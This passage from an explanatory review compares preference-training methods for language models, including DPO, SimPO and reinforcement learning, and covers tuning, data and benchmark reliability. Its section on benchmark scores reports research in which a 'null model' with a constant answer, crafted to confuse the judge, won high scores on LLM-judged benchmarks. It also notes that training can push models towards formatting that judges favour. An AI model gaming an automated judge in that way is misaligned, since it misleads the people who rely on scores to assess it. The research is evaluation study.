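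Li gave the methods equal settings rather than equal tuning. The main experiments list a single $\beta$ of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 for SimPO. If SimPO ran at that $\beta$, its loss had a target difference of $\gamma/\beta = 5$ between the two answers' average log-probabilities. To meet that target, the preferred answer's tokens would have to be, on average, about 150 times as likely as the rejected answer's. With the settings in Meng and colleagues' paper, the ratio is nearer 1.65. *ECHO* (2026) found that losses that average over tokens collapse when $\beta$ is 0.2 or lower, but that SimPO with a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 doesn't collapse within a normal training run. SimPO's last place at this size therefore isn't good evidence against SimPO as people normally use it.

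With a 7-billion-parameter model, the order reversed. SimPO scored 85.8%, DPO 83.9% and SFT 76.4%. These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. But Li found that LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters and attributes the reversal to model size.

Formatting accounts for much of this difference, however. The main measure counts an answer as correct only if it appears in the expected format. Li reports that more lenient answer extraction lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raises SFT's by 3.9, which shrinks the gap between them from 9.4 points to about 0.6. Before this training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% with lenient extraction and 10.7% with strict extraction. So even when answers can be checked without a judge, a method can gain many points by teaching the model the expected format.

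The differences between methods also nearly disappeared outside the training task. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five training methods (DPO, SimPO, SFT and two others) were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.5 points apart on the harder MATH benchmark. On three tests of general reasoning, all five were within 0.5 points of each other.

### How much the settings matter

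A poor choice of settings can lower performance more than any change of loss is likely to raise it. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, kept DPO's loss fixed and varied the learning rate and $\beta$ on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win about 85% of comparisons with the worst. The best DPO model was 176 points above the SFT model it started from, so the worst was about 119 points below the SFT model.

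In the 8-billion-parameter test by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the highest- and lowest-scoring of the four pairwise losses on Arena-Hard differ by the equivalent of about 27 Elo points. This is only roughly comparable with the effect of tuning, because the two figures come from different models and judges, and nobody would knowingly use the worst setting. But an untuned baseline only has to be slightly off its best setting to create a difference of that size.

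Good settings don't reliably carry over between models or datasets either. Mahadik and colleagues ranked the same nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ on every model. The rankings on the two smallest models were similar, but they were negatively correlated with those on the three larger ones. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best of the nine combinations on one preference dataset was the worst on another. A researcher who takes DPO's settings from an earlier paper and tunes only the new loss could find a large improvement that the new loss didn't cause.

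Even a search over $\beta$ can give misleading results if the learning rate stays fixed, because $\beta$ multiplies DPO's gradient. Changing it therefore changes both the speed of learning and the pull towards the reference model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that, at a fixed learning rate, the policy moves little when $\beta$ is very small, most at an intermediate value, and less when $\beta$ is large. Retuning the learning rate partly compensates for this, and adaptive optimisers often hide part of the effect.

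Researchers also have to decide what to tune for. When Mahadik and colleagues picked the setting with the lowest loss on held-out pairs, the resulting model scored about halfway between the best and the worst on their benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of $4\times10^{-7}$ worked better on chat benchmarks, while $2\times10^{-6}$ worked better on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Two fair comparisons of the same losses could therefore reach different results because one tuned for chat and the other for mathematics.

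Shorter runs can reduce the compute needed for thorough tuning. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on the model. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Other researchers try to avoid the search. *ξ-DPO* replaces SimPO's $\beta$ and $\gamma$ with one threshold, which it calculates from the reward gaps in the data before training. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two methods that adjust $\beta$ automatically: β-DPO, which responds to the quality of the pairs, and ε-DPO, which sets a value for each pair. Both methods introduce a new setting, so they reduce tuning but don't eliminate it.

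### Changing the data instead of the loss

Better data can help more than a better loss. In the SimPO experiments on Llama 3 8B Instruct, relabelling the pairs with a stronger reward model increased win rates by 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as switching from DPO to SimPO. Pan and colleagues improved plain DPO just by using better preferred answers.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared public preference datasets while keeping DPO and the training procedure fixed. It then used reward scores to select pairs from these datasets for a new mixture, UltraMix, which did better than larger individual datasets on a range of benchmarks. Fixed settings simplify the comparison, but Mahadik and colleagues' results suggest they may suit some datasets better than others. Part of a dataset's apparent advantage could therefore come from how well it suits the chosen learning rate and $\beta$.

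The effect of a loss can also depend on the data. Length normalisation, for example, helped DPO on the Mistral dataset with a strong length bias but not on the other one. A component that corrects a fault in the pairs can't help much when the pairs don't have that fault, which is one reason a gain in one paper often fails to appear in the next.

### What high benchmark scores can hide

Nearly all the chat results depend on a language model as the judge, and such a judge can fail badly. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every question. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, when the best verified model had 57.5%. Its raw win rate was 76.9%, which length control raised because the answer was short. The null model also scored 83.0% on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10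 on MT-Bench.

The researchers designed that answer specifically to confuse the judge. Constant answers that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons, and an ordinary DPO run has no obvious way to find one that works. The experiment shows that a model can score near the top of all three benchmarks without giving a single useful answer, so a high score alone can't establish that a model is good. It doesn't suggest that SimPO or RainbowPO got their scores this way. A milder and more realistic danger is that training pushes a model towards lists, headings or a confident tone because the judge tends to reward them.

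Even without manipulation, the judges are imprecise. Zhao and colleagues cite agreement with human evaluators of 68.5% for AlpacaEval 2's GPT-4 judge and 67.5% for Llama 3 70B, against 50% for guessing. Averaging over 805 prompts removes most of the random error but not systematic preferences. Mahadik and colleagues found that two judges ranked their DPO models almost identically, except at the smallest size, where the rankings were slightly negatively correlated. But those models differed greatly in quality. Zhao and colleagues' judges compared models a few points apart and often disagreed.

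In Zhao and colleagues' three-pass comparison, SimPO's lead over DPO depends heavily on the judge and on whether win rates are corrected for length. With GPT-4 as the judge, SimPO led by 0.6 points on the raw win rate and by 4.8 after length control, because DPO's answers were about a quarter longer. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, DPO led by 1.7 points on the raw win rate, and SimPO led by 0.8 after length control. If we accept the length correction, SimPO is ahead under both judges, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

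Few variants have support from human evaluators. People preferred RSO and SamPO to DPO in studies run by those methods' inventors, and the Chatbot Arena votes for SimPO included no DPO version for comparison. Most of the checkable evidence comes from mathematics. There, tuned DPO matched or beat the alternatives in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests, and the likelihood term has had mixed results.

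### DPO beside reinforcement learning

Plain DPO has remained the usual choice despite these variants. *When Data is the Algorithm* calls it the most widely adopted approach to preference training and credits its simplicity and efficiency. Zhao and colleagues name the Llama series among the models trained with it. In 2025, Team Olmo, which develops the open OLMo models, published separate datasets for SFT and DPO. Mahadik and colleagues used the SFT data first, then the DPO data.

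Developers can also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when a program can check the answer. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average. This method needs no preference pairs or reward model, but the model has to generate new answers throughout training.

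Li compared reinforcement learning with DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning reached 58.0%, SFT on the dataset's own solutions 54.4%, and DPO 49.1%. DPO's lower score than SFT suggests that preference pairs from a weak model's own attempts were a poor substitute for correct worked solutions. Reinforcement learning also used new answers generated during training, as online DPO would, so the loss function alone doesn't explain its 9-point lead over ordinary DPO. On MATH, reinforcement learning ranked fourth of the five methods, but the scores were too close for the order to mean much. Li reports no reinforcement learning result at 7 billion parameters, where DPO gained 8 points over the starting model.

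DPO and reinforcement learning also suit different tasks. A program can check the answer to an equation or run code against tests, but it can't determine which of two explanations is clearer or which refusal is more tactful. DPO needs only a comparison between responses, so a developer can use it for clarity and tact and keep reinforcement learning for problems with a definite answer.
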